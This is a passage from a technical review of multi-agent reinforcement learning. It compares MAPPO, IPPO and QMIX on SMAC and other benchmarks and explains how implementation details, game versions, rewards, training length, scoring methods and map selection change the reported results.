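With five players, MAPPO's average is 2.29 points higher than IPPO's, but its best seed is only 0.62 points higher. Much of MAPPO's advantage is therefore reliability, since some IPPO runs ended well below IPPO's best.

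Hanabi suits a global value network because each player's own cards strongly affect the score but are hidden from that player. Suppose two deals look the same to a player, but the team would score 24 with one and 18 with the other. IPPO's network can only predict the average, 21, so the player's action looks 3 points too good after the first deal and 3 points too bad after the second. A network that receives the hidden cards can predict 24 and 18, which removes this noise from the advantages.

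#### The argument for IPPO

*Is MAPPO All You Need in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?*, a 2024 post for the blog track of the machine learning conference ICLR, argues that MAPPO does not outperform IPPO. It compares the programs' code and reports new runs on five SMAC maps, without giving the number of seeds. One of the programs is Noisy-MAPPO, which adds a fixed random vector for each agent to the global state. The win rates, in per cent, were:

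| Algorithm | 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 5m_vs_6m | corridor | 27m_vs_30m | MMM2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO without agent-specific input | 53 | 26 | 3 | 95 | 93 |
| IPPO | 84 | 88 | 98 | 75 | 87 |
| MAPPO with the pruned state | 85 | 89 | 100 | 94 | 90 |
| Noisy-MAPPO | 87 | 89 | 100 | 100 | 96 |

IPPO beats the plain version of MAPPO on three of the five maps and loses on two, while the pruned version at least matches IPPO on all five. The post calls the pruned version "IPPO with global information" because its value predictions differ between agents, whereas Yu and colleagues call it MAPPO. Their disagreement is mostly about names. Both sets of results support giving the value network global and agent-specific information together.

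The plain version's 3% on corridor is also close to the anonymous 2020 benchmark's score of 0. An input without agent-specific features could explain the score of 0, but so could other settings.

It's less clear why agent-specific input helps so much. The post suggests several reasons, including implicit credit assignment, where the input helps work out which agent deserves credit for a reward. This is doubtful because all the agents receive the same reward. The true expected return from a given state is therefore the same for each of them, and the output of a perfect value network with the full state wouldn't depend on the agent's ID.

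Missing local features can't be the whole explanation either. Noisy-MAPPO won every battle on corridor, even though its random vector works only as an ID and contains no information about the battle. This result better fits another of the post's suggestions, that an ID makes the network's errors differ somewhat between agents, so they may partly cancel out. But Noisy-MAPPO has its own codebase, so other differences may have contributed to its scores.

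#### What the theory predicts

Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, analysed whether a global critic should help in principle. Their critics estimate action values, and they assume that each critic has fully converged. A local critic, which receives only agent $i$'s history $h_i$ and action $a_i$, then equals the average of the global one over what the other agents, written $j$, might have observed and done:

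$$Q_i(h_i, a_i) = \mathbb{E}_{h_j, a_j}\big( Q(h_i, h_j, a_i, a_j) \big)$$

The policy gradient multiplies the critic's value by a factor that depends only on $h_i$ and $a_i$, so the expected gradient is the same whether the critic averages over teammates' observations and actions or the averaging happens over many updates. The global critic's gradient has at least as much variance, because each update uses one particular combination of those observations and actions instead of the average.

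In a small game that illustrates this effect, one agent chooses cereal or pickles and the other chooses milk or vodka. Cereal with milk earns 3, pickles with vodka earns 1, and the other combinations earn nothing. If the second agent chooses each drink half the time, a global critic values cereal at 3 when the drink is milk and at 0 when it is vodka, while a local critic always values it at 1.5. Both critics give cereal the higher value on average, but the local critic's updates vary less.

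Global critics also failed to solve the Climb Game, a classic coordination problem in which two agents earn 11 if both choose their first action but lose 30 if one chooses its first and the other its second. While the partner still chooses at random, the first action is worth about −6.3 on average, so the agents learn to avoid it. Lyu and colleagues ran each method 50 times, and agents with either type of critic settled on a safe combination that earns 5. The global critic had learned that the best combination was worth 11, but that didn't help the separate policies reach it.

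In larger tests, including SMAC, local and global critics performed similarly on most tasks, and the local critic was more stable on several others. In a task where agents had to catch a moving target together, the global critic fell further behind the local one as the grid grew from 4 × 4 to 12 × 12 cells.

This theory applies only partly to MAPPO. Neither MAPPO's value network nor IPPO's receives the agents' actions, so the two algorithms would be identical in the breakfast game. Both also subtract the network's prediction from the observed return, and global information can reduce noise when the prediction is used this way, as in the Hanabi example. The theory also assumes full convergence. While the policies are still changing, a global network may learn faster because its training targets are often less noisy, and Lyu and colleagues expect this to offset some of the extra variance.

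Three years later, *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, 2024) extended the analysis to critics that receive only the state. When agents can't see everything, such critics can bias the policy gradient by an unbounded amount. For example, in a task where a tiger is behind one of two doors, agents can listen before opening one. Listening gives the agents information but doesn't move the tiger, so the state and the critic's value stay the same, and the value doesn't reflect the benefit of listening.

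Lyu and colleagues recommend giving the critic both the state and the agents' histories, which removes the bias. A recurrent MAPPO with agent-specific input comes closer to this than a feedforward network that receives only the state. They found no significant difference between types of critic on most of the benchmarks they tested, and they point out that many popular benchmarks hide little from the agents. The similar scores of IPPO and MAPPO on most SMAC maps may therefore have more to do with the maps than with the algorithms.

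#### Measuring the value network's errors

Lee and colleagues tested this idea by designing scenarios that depend on global information to different degrees. Agents in TABX see only a fan-shaped area in front of them. In the crossfire scenario, each agent can work out most of the enemy's situation from its own view. In clover, the agents start back to back, so each sees a different part of the battlefield. In ribbon, enemies can also approach from blind spots.

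To measure the value networks' error, they picked 128 states from each policy's own games, played 128 continuations from each state, and compared the average return with the network's prediction. MAPPO's error was substantially lower than IPPO's in scenarios that required global information, but MAPPO had little or no advantage where local observations were enough.

The win rates followed a similar pattern. IPPO won more often than MAPPO in crossfire and two other scenarios where global information adds little. When Lee and colleagues extended training in ribbon to a billion steps, MAPPO eventually won nearly every battle, while IPPO still performed poorly. Both algorithms used the same hyperparameters and were not tuned separately.

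Across eight scenarios, the algorithm with the lower value error tended to have the higher return, with a correlation of −0.82 between the differences in error and in return. Better predictions may have caused the better play, but good play could also reduce the error, because a team that wins almost every battle has more predictable returns. The ribbon result is stronger evidence that global information can matter, because IPPO still struggled there after ten times the usual amount of training.

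If the best input depends on the situation, a program could choose between local and global information during training. *TANDEM* (Saleh Abadi, Eck and colleagues, 2026) modifies MAPPO to do this. It evaluates one value network twice at each step, once with the global state and once with only the information the agent will have when it acts. If the two evaluations agree on whether an action was better or worse than expected, the policy trains on the local estimate; otherwise, it trains on the global one. Compared with six baselines, TANDEM had the best return in eight of nine test setups. Removing the choice between estimates reduced performance most in a firefighting task where both agents and fires come and go.

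## Which implementation details turn QMIX from weak to strong?

QMIX has no clipping parameter and no advantages to normalise, so many of the settings that matter for MAPPO don't apply to it. In 2021, Hu and colleagues looked for the settings that matter for QMIX by varying six separately on SMAC maps, mostly hard ones, with five runs per experiment. They retold the study in 2023 for the ICLR blog track and explained the mechanisms at more length. Both versions present the results mainly as learning curves and give exact gains for only some of the six experiments.

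### The optimiser and the number of parallel games

The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes in a network's weights. QMIX and most of its variants originally used RMSProp, which changes a weight $w$ by

$$\Delta w = -\eta \, \frac{g_t}{\sqrt{v_t} + \delta}$$

where $g_t$ is the latest gradient for that weight, $v_t$ is a running average of its square, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Adam follows nearly the same rule but replaces $g_t$ with a running average of recent gradients, a feature known as momentum. If a weight's gradient alternates between +3 and −1, RMSProp moves the weight back and forth, while Adam moves it steadily in one direction.

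Switching from RMSProp to Adam raised QMIX's win rate on corridor by 100 percentage points when eight copies of the game ran in parallel. Hu and colleagues suspect that momentum helps the networks quickly fit the new data from the parallel games. The result also undermines the claim, made in the paper that introduced the rival algorithm VMIX, that Q-learning itself caused QMIX's poor results under parallel sampling.

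The number of parallel games matters too, because it determines how often the networks learn. If the program plays $P$ battles of $E$ steps at once and then updates the networks, a budget of $S$ steps allows

$$I = \frac{S}{E \cdot P}$$

updates. With 10 million steps and 60-step battles, one game at a time allows about 167,000 updates and eight games allow about 21,000. For the same amount of experience, Hu and colleagues found that fewer parallel games led to better final performance, though training took longer and was less stable. They changed the size of the replay buffer in proportion to the number of games, so that the stored experience was equally fresh in every run.

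They still used eight parallel games in their main SMAC experiments because this let them collect 10 million steps in nine hours on a desktop computer. A program can also make up for the lost updates by doing several passes per training step. CleanMARL's documentation describes this as a way to keep the number of updates consistent when games run in parallel.

### Multi-step targets

QMIX's usual target consists of one reward plus the predicted value of the next state. Early in training that prediction is often badly wrong, and the error passes into the target. A target that includes $n$ actual rewards before it relies on a prediction is less exposed to this error:

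$$G_t^{(n)} = \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \gamma^k r_{t+k} + \gamma^n \max_{\mathbf{a}} Q_{\text{tot}}(s_{t+n}, \mathbf{a}; \theta^-)$$

Peng's Q(λ), a method from the 1990s, averages these targets over all values of $n$, with weights that shrink as $n$ grows:

$$G_t^{\lambda} = (1-\lambda) \sum_{n \ge 1} \lambda^{n-1} G_t^{(n)}$$

When the battle ends, the remaining weight goes to the actual return. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the usual QMIX target, and setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the actual return alone, much as in GAE.

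Suppose a team will receive a reward of 10 for victory and nothing before it, and an untrained network predicts 0 everywhere. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the targets are:

| $\lambda$ | Victory reward 2 steps later | Victory reward 10 steps later |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.88 | almost 0 |
| 0.6 | 3.53 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 7.94 | 3.15 |

A larger $\lambda$ lets the reward for winning affect the value estimates of earlier states in a single update, whereas the usual target carries it back one step at a time over repeated updates.

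Hu and colleagues found that Q(λ) made QMIX learn faster and significantly better, but that $\lambda = 0.9$ hurt performance. They chose 0.6 as a general setting and later recommended a small value such as 0.5. A large $\lambda$ adds noise, and it makes the targets depend more on rewards in stored battles, which reflect the policies that played them. If an agent attacks at the right moment and a teammate then makes a random exploratory move that loses the battle, the loss lowers the attack's target value when $\lambda$ is large. Peng's method doesn't correct for this, and it is guaranteed to converge only if the policy that collects the data stays close to the one being learned.

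### The replay buffer

The size of the replay buffer largely determines how far the data lag behind the current policy. Researchers usually make the buffer large in single-agent Q-learning, but Hu and colleagues compared buffers of 5,000 and 20,000 episodes and found that QMIX learned more stably with the smaller one. If a battle lasts 60 steps, the smaller buffer holds the last 300,000 steps of play and the larger one holds the last 1.2 million.

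They argue that this happens because stored experience goes out of date faster when several agents change their behaviour at once. This is the non-stationarity problem again. However, Hu and colleagues report that performance also fell when they shrank the buffer below PyMARL's default of 5,000 episodes.

### Network width and exploration

PyMARL's agents have a recurrent network with 64 hidden units. Widening QMIX's networks to 256 units, which gives the recurrent layer about 16 times as many weights, raised the win rate on 3s5z_vs_3s6z by 18 points. Most of the benefit came from widening the recurrent network rather than the mixing network, perhaps because only the recurrent network carries information from earlier in the battle. A new algorithm with wider agent networks than its QMIX baseline could therefore gain many points from the extra width alone.

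QMIX explores by having each agent choose a random action with probability $\epsilon$ (unrelated to PPO's clipping parameter), which falls linearly from 1 to 0.05 over a set number of steps and then stays there. Hu and colleagues extended the decline from 100,000 steps to 500,000, which raised the win rate by 38 points on 6h_vs_8z and by 23 on 3s5z_vs_3s6z. Extending it to a million steps made training collapse.

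This setting is hard to get right because the agents explore independently. On 6h_vs_8z, the chance that none of the six agents explores at a given step is $0.5^6$, or about 1.6%, when $\epsilon = 0.5$, and about 74% when $\epsilon = 0.05$. A slow decline in $\epsilon$ gives the team more time to find a useful tactic by chance, but for most of that time the agents can rarely carry out a coordinated plan.

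Hu and colleagues attribute the collapse to this extra noise. That may be right, but it isn't a full explanation, because in a run of 10 million steps, a million steps of declining exploration would still leave nine million to recover.

### All the changes together

Hu and colleagues then tuned all of these settings except the number of parallel games separately for each map. They compared the result with an ordinary QMIX, which used RMSProp, one-step targets and batches of 128 episodes. The table gives the best median win rates, in per cent, on the Hard and Super-Hard maps where the two versions differed:

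| Map | Ordinary QMIX | QMIX tuned per map |
|---|---|---|
| 3s_vs_5z | 96 | 100 |
| 8m_vs_9m | 84 | 100 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 84 | 90 |
| MMM2 | 98 | 100 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 56 | 100 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 3 | 93 |
| corridor | 0 | 100 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 0 | 93 |

The improvement is concentrated on four maps. Ordinary QMIX already won at least 98% of battles on the study's five Easy maps, so results on those maps wouldn't reveal a weak baseline. Results on MMM2 wouldn't either, although it is a Super-Hard map.

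The tuned column benefits from a large search. The QMIX grid covered two optimisers, two learning rates, three batch sizes, three buffer sizes, four values of $\lambda$ and four exploration lengths, a total of 576 combinations before any change in network width. Reaching 93% on 3s5z_vs_3s6z also required 256 hidden units, and reaching 93% on 6h_vs_8z required $\lambda = 0.3$.

The results in the ordinary column use RMSProp with eight parallel games, the pairing that failed in the optimiser experiment. Part of the jump on corridor therefore comes from replacing a poor combination of settings. That can't explain all of it, since the paper that introduced SMAC also reported 0% for QMIX on corridor.

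### Two careful versions of QMIX

A reader might suspect that only careless researchers end up with a weak QMIX. Yu and colleagues were not careless. They wrote their own version of QMIX and tuned it with a grid search as large as the one for MAPPO. Their scores still differ greatly from those of Hu and colleagues, who also tested a version with general settings chosen on just two maps. The median win rates, in per cent, were:

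| Map | Yu and colleagues | Hu and colleagues, ordinary | Hu and colleagues, general settings | Hu and colleagues, tuned per map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6h_vs_8z | 9.4 | 0 | 84 | 93 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 39.1 | 56 | 100 | 100 |
| corridor | 84.4 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 82.8 | 3 | 75 | 93 |
| MMM2 | 87.5 | 98 | 100 | 100 |

Which team's QMIX is better depends on the map. The version by Yu and colleagues beats the one with general settings on 3s5z_vs_3s6z but trails it by about 75 points on 6h_vs_8z.

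The supplementary material of Yu and colleagues lists the settings for their QMIX, which makes it possible to rule out some causes of the gap on 6h_vs_8z. The comparison below is with the general settings of Hu and colleagues:

| Difference to check | Yu and colleagues | Hu and colleagues | Could it explain the gap on 6h_vs_8z? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | Adam | Adam | No |
| Replay buffer | 5,000 episodes | 5,000 episodes | No |
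| Recurrent network | 64 units | 64 units | No |
| Training length | Up to 10 million steps | 10 million steps | No |
| Exploration | 50,000 steps | 500,000 steps | Yes, a large part |
| Target | No multi-step setting listed | Q(λ), $\lambda = 0.6$ | Possibly |
| Batch size | 32 episodes | 128 episodes | Possibly |
| Learning rate | 0.0005 | 0.001 | Unlikely by itself |
| Reward and input normalisation | On | Not listed | Possibly |

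The learning rate is an unlikely cause because Yu and colleagues included 0.001 in their search. They did not include the length of exploration or multi-step targets, so their search couldn't have found the changes that most improved Hu and colleagues' results on this map.

The game version probably doesn't explain the gap either. Hu and colleagues used StarCraft II 4.10, the same version Velu and Yu specify in the installation notes for their QMIX code in *Off-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (MARL) Algorithms*.

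The way the two teams summarised their runs can't explain the gap. The six seeds of Yu and colleagues had a standard deviation of only 2.0 points on 6h_vs_8z, so even their best seed can't have scored more than about 16%. On 27m_vs_30m, the standard deviation was 9.8 points, which puts the limit at about 71%. Both teams reported medians. In the blog version, Hu and colleagues dropped the highest and lowest scores first, but that doesn't change the median.

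The cause on 27m_vs_30m is harder to find, because Hu and colleagues used only 100,000 exploration steps there. Neither Adam nor a batch of 128 episodes was enough for a high score on its own. Yu and colleagues used Adam and won 39.1% of battles, and the ordinary QMIX of Hu and colleagues used that batch size and won 56%. The multi-step target is a plausible cause, but the combination of Adam with large batches or the somewhat longer exploration could also be responsible.

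On the corridor map, Yu and colleagues' QMIX won 84.4% of games, while the ordinary QMIX of Hu and colleagues won none. The best-supported explanation is the optimiser. Yu and colleagues used Adam, and in Hu and colleagues' experiments, switching to Adam raised the win rate on this map by 100 percentage points. More updates may also have helped, because Yu and colleagues trained their networks after every episode, while Hu and colleagues collected eight episodes at a time.

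The input to the mixing network also affects the result, much as the value network's input does in MAPPO. When Yu and colleagues gave the mixing network every agent's local observation as well as the global state, QMIX's win rate rose from 9.4% to 39.8% on 6h_vs_8z but fell slightly on corridor, from 84.4% to 81.2%. Adding these observations can therefore improve a weak QMIX on 6h_vs_8z, as longer exploration can.

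### Why the individual gains don't add up

It is tempting to take the 75-point gap on 6h_vs_8z, subtract the 38 points that longer exploration was worth, and assign the other 37 to the remaining differences. This would be valid only if each setting had the same effect whatever the others were. For two changes $A$ and $B$, the combined gain in win rate is

$$\text{gain}(A \text{ and } B) = \text{gain}(A) + \text{gain}(B) + \text{interaction}$$

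and an experiment that varies one setting at a time doesn't measure the last term.

The interaction can be negative simply because a win rate can't exceed 100%. On corridor, Adam accounts for the entire gain, so no other change can add anything after it. If another change first raised the win rate to 60%, Adam could add at most 40 points.

Two changes can also improve results more together than the sum of their separate gains. Suppose longer exploration produces a few lucky wins, but one-step targets propagate the reward from those wins too slowly for the agents to learn much. Multi-step targets alone would also do little, because there would be no wins to learn from. Together, the two changes could turn a losing team into a winning one. On 3s5z_vs_3s6z, the measured gains from width and exploration add up to 41 points, while the fully tuned version gained 90. The other settings may account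 for the remaining 49 points, but some of those points may come from interactions between settings.

Several of the mechanisms above make it likely that these details interact. A smaller buffer holds fresher data, which makes a larger $\lambda$ safer, so the best $\lambda$ depends on the size of the buffer. Running games in parallel reduces the number of updates, so each update has to achieve more, which may be why the optimiser mattered so much in those runs.

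Separating these effects would require testing every combination of the details, as Engstrom and colleagues did for four details of PPO. Six two-way choices make 64 combinations. With five seeds per combination and nine hours per run, one map would take 2,880 hours, or 120 days, on a single desktop computer.

### Do newer papers confirm these settings?

Some recent papers use Hu and colleagues' settings for their baselines. *MA-JEPA* (2026) runs QMIX with Adam, $\lambda = 0.6$, batches of 128 episodes, a buffer of 5,000 and eight parallel games. *Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the tuned settings from the same codebase, PyMARL2, on SMACv2. But using these settings for a baseline doesn't test whether each one helps on the new benchmark.

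Some recent papers still use the older defaults. *Heterogeneous Value Decomposition Policy Fusion for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2025) trains its SMAC baselines with RMSProp and reduces exploration over 50,000 steps, or 100,000 on 6h_vs_8z and 3s5z_vs_3s6z. *Conditional Diffusion Model for Multi-Agent Dynamic Task Decomposition* (2025) also uses RMSProp, with 50,000 steps on Easy and Hard maps and 100,000 on Super-Hard ones. *HyPOLE* (2026) takes QMIX from the original PyMARL and keeps the 50,000 steps. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, using 100,000 steps on 6h_vs_8z scored 38 points lower than the better setting.

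In preliminary experiments for *Beyond Monotonicity*, Hu, Cui and colleagues (2025) found that more exploration didn't improve the original QMIX. They are a different team from the one that ran the 2021 experiments. Their main comparison used the SMAC maps 3s_vs_5z, corridor and 3s5z_vs_3s6z, so the result doesn't directly contradict the gain on 6h_vs_8z. But if they tried more exploration on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, the result conflicts with the 23-point gain on that map.

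More exploration did help when Hu, Cui and colleagues removed QMIX's monotonicity condition. Their full method, which also adds multi-step targets and an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states, beat QMIX on all three maps. By contrast, in the 2021 study, Hu and colleagues removed the condition from two policy-based algorithms that don't need it for choosing actions, and both learned less efficiently. The condition's effect may therefore depend on the algorithm around it and on how the agents explore, another interaction that a single ablation can miss.

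The clearest departure from the 2021 advice comes from a task with rare rewards. *MARL Warehouse Robots* (2025) tunes QMIX for the kind of simulated warehouse in which the QMIX of Papoudakis and colleagues had learned almost nothing. Its configuration differs from the defaults as follows:

| Setting | Default | Tuned for the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration steps | 50,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Training steps | 2,000,000 | 20,000,000 |
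| Replay buffer | 5,000 | 200,000 |
| Batch size | 32 | 256 |

Exploration now declines over a quarter of the training run instead of a fortieth. *MARL Warehouse Robots* describes this change as critical, because agents that stop exploring too early never discover the deliveries that earn a reward. This supports the advice to explore for longer on hard tasks, but the five-million-step decline is five times as long as the one that made training collapse on SMAC.

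The larger buffer contradicts the advice to keep the buffer small. One possible reason for it is that successful deliveries are so rare early in training that they are worth keeping, even when the policy that achieved them is long out of date. But buffer size, batch size, training length and exploration all changed together, so this configuration can't show that the larger buffer itself helped.

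## When do two papers using one benchmark measure different things?

Two papers can run identical copies of QMIX or MAPPO on SMAC and still report different scores. They may use different versions of the game, give the agents different observations or rewards, train for different lengths of time, or calculate the score differently. Results tables often omit these choices.

### The version of StarCraft II

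SMAC runs on a commercial game that has changed over time. WhiRL's *SMAC*, the user guide from the Oxford research group behind the benchmark, warns that performance "is not always comparable between versions". Samvelyan and colleagues used version 4.6.2 of the game for the original SMAC results, and the guide tells users of the current release not to compare their results with those.

Researchers have split between two versions of StarCraft II. *RiskQ* (2023) uses 4.6 to match the papers that introduced QMIX and two later value-decomposition methods, and *AIR* (2024) also uses a 4.6 release, 4.6.2. The installation notes for MAPPO's code, *on-policy*, specify 4.10.

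*Mingling Foresight with Imagination* (2022) calls version 4.6.2 the difficult one and notes that SMAC's difficulty classes are based on it. It predicts that switching to 4.10 would not change the ranking of algorithms much. *RiskQ* offers a small test on one map, MMM2, where its new method still performed well on 4.10.

Scores from different papers can't isolate the effect of the StarCraft II version. In *Mingling Foresight with Imagination*, QMIX failed on the corridor map with version 4.6.2, while Yu and colleagues' QMIX won 84.4% of battles there with a newer version. The older version doesn't necessarily explain the failure, because Hu and colleagues' ordinary QMIX also won no battles on corridor with version 4.10.

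### Altered copies of an environment

In *Dispelling the Mirage of Progress in Offline MARL*, Formanek, Tilbury and colleagues (2024) studied algorithms that learn from recorded games instead of playing new ones. They found that recordings of 5m_vs_6m from two earlier papers were incompatible, although the map had the same name in both. One team had used a modified version of SMAC that Formanek and colleagues trace to the MAPPO codebase. They write that this version has "important differences from the original" but don't list them.

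Published descriptions suggest two differences. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard observation as movement options, features of visible enemies and allies, and the agent's own features. It doesn't mention an agent ID, which Yu and colleagues include in their local observations. If the ID has one position per agent, it adds five numbers to each observation on 5m_vs_6m, so a network built for one version can't use recordings from the other. The second difference is the agent-specific inputs that Yu and colleagues added for the value network.

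These changes don't necessarily make the task easier. A program for the standard version can append the ID itself, so that the policies receive the same information in both versions.

Papers differ even in how they describe SMAC's default settings. *Value-Decomposition Multi-Agent Actor-Critics* (2020) reports using the defaults and lists teammates' last actions and the surrounding terrain among the features each agent observes. The 2026 description mentions neither. Either the two papers used different options or one description is inaccurate.

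Some papers change the benchmark deliberately. *Dynamic Sight Range Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a version of SMAC that builds the global state by joining the agents' observations. A MAPPO baseline that relies on this state gets the kind of input that worked worst in Yu and colleagues' experiments.

Agents Lab's *SMAClite* recreates SMAC in a lightweight simulator that doesn't need StarCraft II. In the simulator, attacks deal damage instantly and units don't have the usual short delay before attacking. This could matter on a map such as 3s_vs_5z, where success depends on well-timed retreats.

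The particle environments (MPE) also exist in several versions. The PettingZoo library maintains a standard one, but Formanek and colleagues found that a 2022 paper used its own code, which differs from PettingZoo's. *Regularized Softmax Deep Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (2021) altered one MPE task so that an agent picks a single action from a list instead of making several choices at once. An agent with five possible moves and four possible messages, for example, would pick from a list of 20 move-message pairs.

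One team gave every agent in a simulated-robot benchmark a global observation instead of the usual partial one. As in the football drills, this leaves little difference between IPPO and MAPPO, whatever their relative strengths on the standard task.

### Team rewards and individual rewards

In Google Research Football, Yu and colleagues gave all players the same reward, the sum of the players' individual rewards. Suppose three players each earn 0.1 for helping to move the ball forward. Each player receives 0.3 if rewards are summed, but 0.1 if they are averaged or kept individual. The same play therefore produces returns that differ by a factor of three, so a paper that reports returns has to specify which rule it used.

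The reward rule also affects learning. With individual rewards, a player can more easily learn which of its actions helped, but it may also learn to keep the ball when passing would be better for the team. A shared reward removes that incentive, but it also credits players for their teammates' actions. Reporting success rates instead of returns makes the units comparable, but the agents have still trained on different tasks.

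How often the reward arrives can matter even more. *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (2025) tested IPPO with sparse rewards, without SMAC's usual rewards for damage and kills. IPPO won no battles on 3m, 2s3z or 6h_vs_8z. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, its median win rate was 100% on 3m and 2s3z and 84.4% on 6h_vs_8z. The implementations probably differed as well, but 3m is so easy that the reward is the most likely cause of IPPO's failure on that map.

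### Training length

Yu and colleagues compared MAPPO with RODE, an algorithm that assigns roles to agents, using the scores from RODE's own paper. They reported MAPPO's results both at the end of training and after the same number of steps as RODE. Training ended when MAPPO converged or reached 10 million steps. The table gives median win rates, in per cent, for MAPPO with the agent-specific state:

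| Map | MAPPO, full length | MAPPO, RODE's length | RODE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3s5z | 96.9 | 53.1 | 93.8 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 88.3 | 68.8 | 71.1 |
| MMM2 | 87.5 | 28.1 | 89.8 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 63.3 | 18.8 | 96.8 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 85.9 | 89.1 | 96.8 |
| corridor | 98.4 | 93.8 | 65.6 |

On MMM2, MAPPO trails RODE by almost 62 points after the shorter training run and by about 2 after the full one. A researcher could truthfully report either 28.1% or 87.5% as the MAPPO baseline. The lower score measures how much MAPPO learns from limited experience, and the higher one how well it eventually plays. Comparing a fully trained MAPPO with the published RODE score would be unfair, since RODE might have improved with more training.

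Training length matters much less on corridor, where MAPPO leads RODE by 28 points even at the shorter length.

Gorsane and colleagues found that 2 million steps was the most common training length in their 75 papers, but the longest was 230 million.

More training doesn't always improve an algorithm's performance. On the map 8m, Formanek and colleagues compared a version of QMIX for recorded data with behaviour cloning, which imitates the recorded actions. QMIX was ahead after 25,000 network updates, but its performance then deteriorated, and behaviour cloning was ahead after 50,000. A researcher who preferred QMIX could have stopped at 25,000 and reported that it performed better. These training lengths can't be compared with the 10 million steps of Yu and colleagues, which count moves in a game rather than network updates.

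### Final, best and typical scores

A training run produces a series of test results, and papers reduce this series to one number in different ways. The following invented example shows the win rates of two algorithms, in per cent, in ten tests during training:

| Test | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm A | 20 | 45 | 70 | 85 | 90 | 95 | 60 | 80 | 75 | 50 |
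| Algorithm B | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 65 | 70 | 75 | 80 |

The same curves give these scores:

| Score | Algorithm A | Algorithm B |
|---|---|---|
| Final test | 50 | 80 |
| Best test | 95 | 80 |
| Median of the last ten tests | 72.5 | 55 |
| Average over training | 67 | 50 |

Algorithm B scores 30 points higher than A on the final test but at least 15 points lower on every other measure. The choice between them depends partly on how people will use the policy. If they can save a copy during training, they can use A at its peak, but if they have to use the policy from the last update, B is the better choice.

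Luck also inflates the best test result. Suppose a policy wins 80% of battles in the long run, and a researcher tests it ten times with 32 battles each time. The best of the ten results will average about 90%, even though the policy never changes. Retesting the selected policy in new battles removes this bias.

Reporting the highest return during training instead of the final return can greatly change how two algorithms compare. Formanek and colleagues trained two algorithms on poor-quality recordings of a simulated four-legged robot. The final returns were 839 and −1,464, but the highest returns during training were 975 and 967. A table of only the highest returns would show the two algorithms as nearly tied, and readers would not see that the second one later collapsed.

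*MAGIC* (2026) scores the same five runs by final win rate and by area under the learning curve, which is in effect the average win rate over training. On MMM2, MAPPO scores 81.4% by the first measure and 51.5% by the second. The second figure is lower because of slower progress early in training, not because the final policy is weaker.

Even a single paper can calculate scores differently for different environments. Yu and colleagues used the median of the last ten tests on SMAC but the mean of the last ten in football.

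Win rate and return can also give different results. In *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the new algorithm had a slightly higher return than QMIX on SMACv2 but a comparable win rate. The paper argues that return is the better measure because it is what the algorithms maximise. That is reasonable for comparing learning algorithms, but agents can raise their return by dealing a lot of damage without winning, which is the purpose of the battle.

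Papers can also differ in how agents pick their actions during tests. WhiRL's PyMARL library tests agents without exploration, so QMIX always takes the action with the highest value. A PPO policy gives each action a probability, and the program can either take the most likely action or sample one from those probabilities. If ten agents each give their most likely action a probability of 95%, sampling will make all ten take their most likely actions on only about 60% of steps. Always taking the most likely action avoids these slips, but it can hurt performance when some randomness keeps the agents from getting stuck.

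### Which maps a paper includes

SMAC has 23 maps, and researchers have not agreed on a standard set to use. Gorsane and colleagues tested how much the selection matters by reanalysing raw data from Samvelyan and colleagues, which cover five runs each of QMIX, VDN and two other algorithms on 14 maps. With all 14 maps included, they confirmed the original conclusion that QMIX performs better than VDN and learns faster.

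Gorsane and colleagues then kept only six maps, which they described as two easy, two medium and two hard: 2s_vs_1sc, bane_vs_bane, 3s_vs_5z, 5m_vs_6m, 6h_vs_8z and corridor. With the same algorithms and runs, their analysis now showed no difference in performance between QMIX and VDN, and VDN learned faster.

The remaining maps help explain this. On 5m_vs_6m, QMIX and VDN were the best algorithms in 2019, and both had stopped improving. On corridor, QMIX won no battles, so it couldn't lead there. The subset also leaves out MMM2, where QMIX can do very well.

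Gorsane and colleagues show that a normal-looking selection of maps can reverse a conclusion, but not how often that happens, because they report only one of the 3,003 ways to choose six maps from 14. A researcher who chooses maps before running the experiments might get a misleading set by chance, while one who chooses afterwards can pick a favourable set.

Papers that use different maps are harder to compare, even if nobody chose the maps for their results. Formanek and colleagues examined five papers on learning from recorded data and found no SMAC map that appeared in all of them. *QSIM* tests on eight SMAC maps, but on SMACv2 it uses only two of the three StarCraft races, Terran and Protoss. It leaves out Zerg, the race every algorithm struggled with most when Ellis, Cook and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *SMACv2*.

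### Maps that agents can win without looking

A SMAC map always starts with the same units in the same places, and little in the battle is random, so Ellis and colleagues suspected that agents could win by memorising a sequence of actions. They trained versions of MAPPO and QMIX whose policies received only the agent's ID and the current time step. These agents could not observe allies or enemies, although the training algorithm still had access to the global state.

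Blind MAPPO did as well as normal MAPPO on 2s3z, 3s5z, 1c3s5z and bane_vs_bane. It did much worse than normal MAPPO on 8m_vs_9m and 27m_vs_30m, but still won many battles. It learned nothing on 2c_vs_64zg, where blind QMIX did well. Neither algorithm learned a good blind policy on 5m_vs_6m, 3s5z_vs_3s6z, 6h_vs_8z or corridor.

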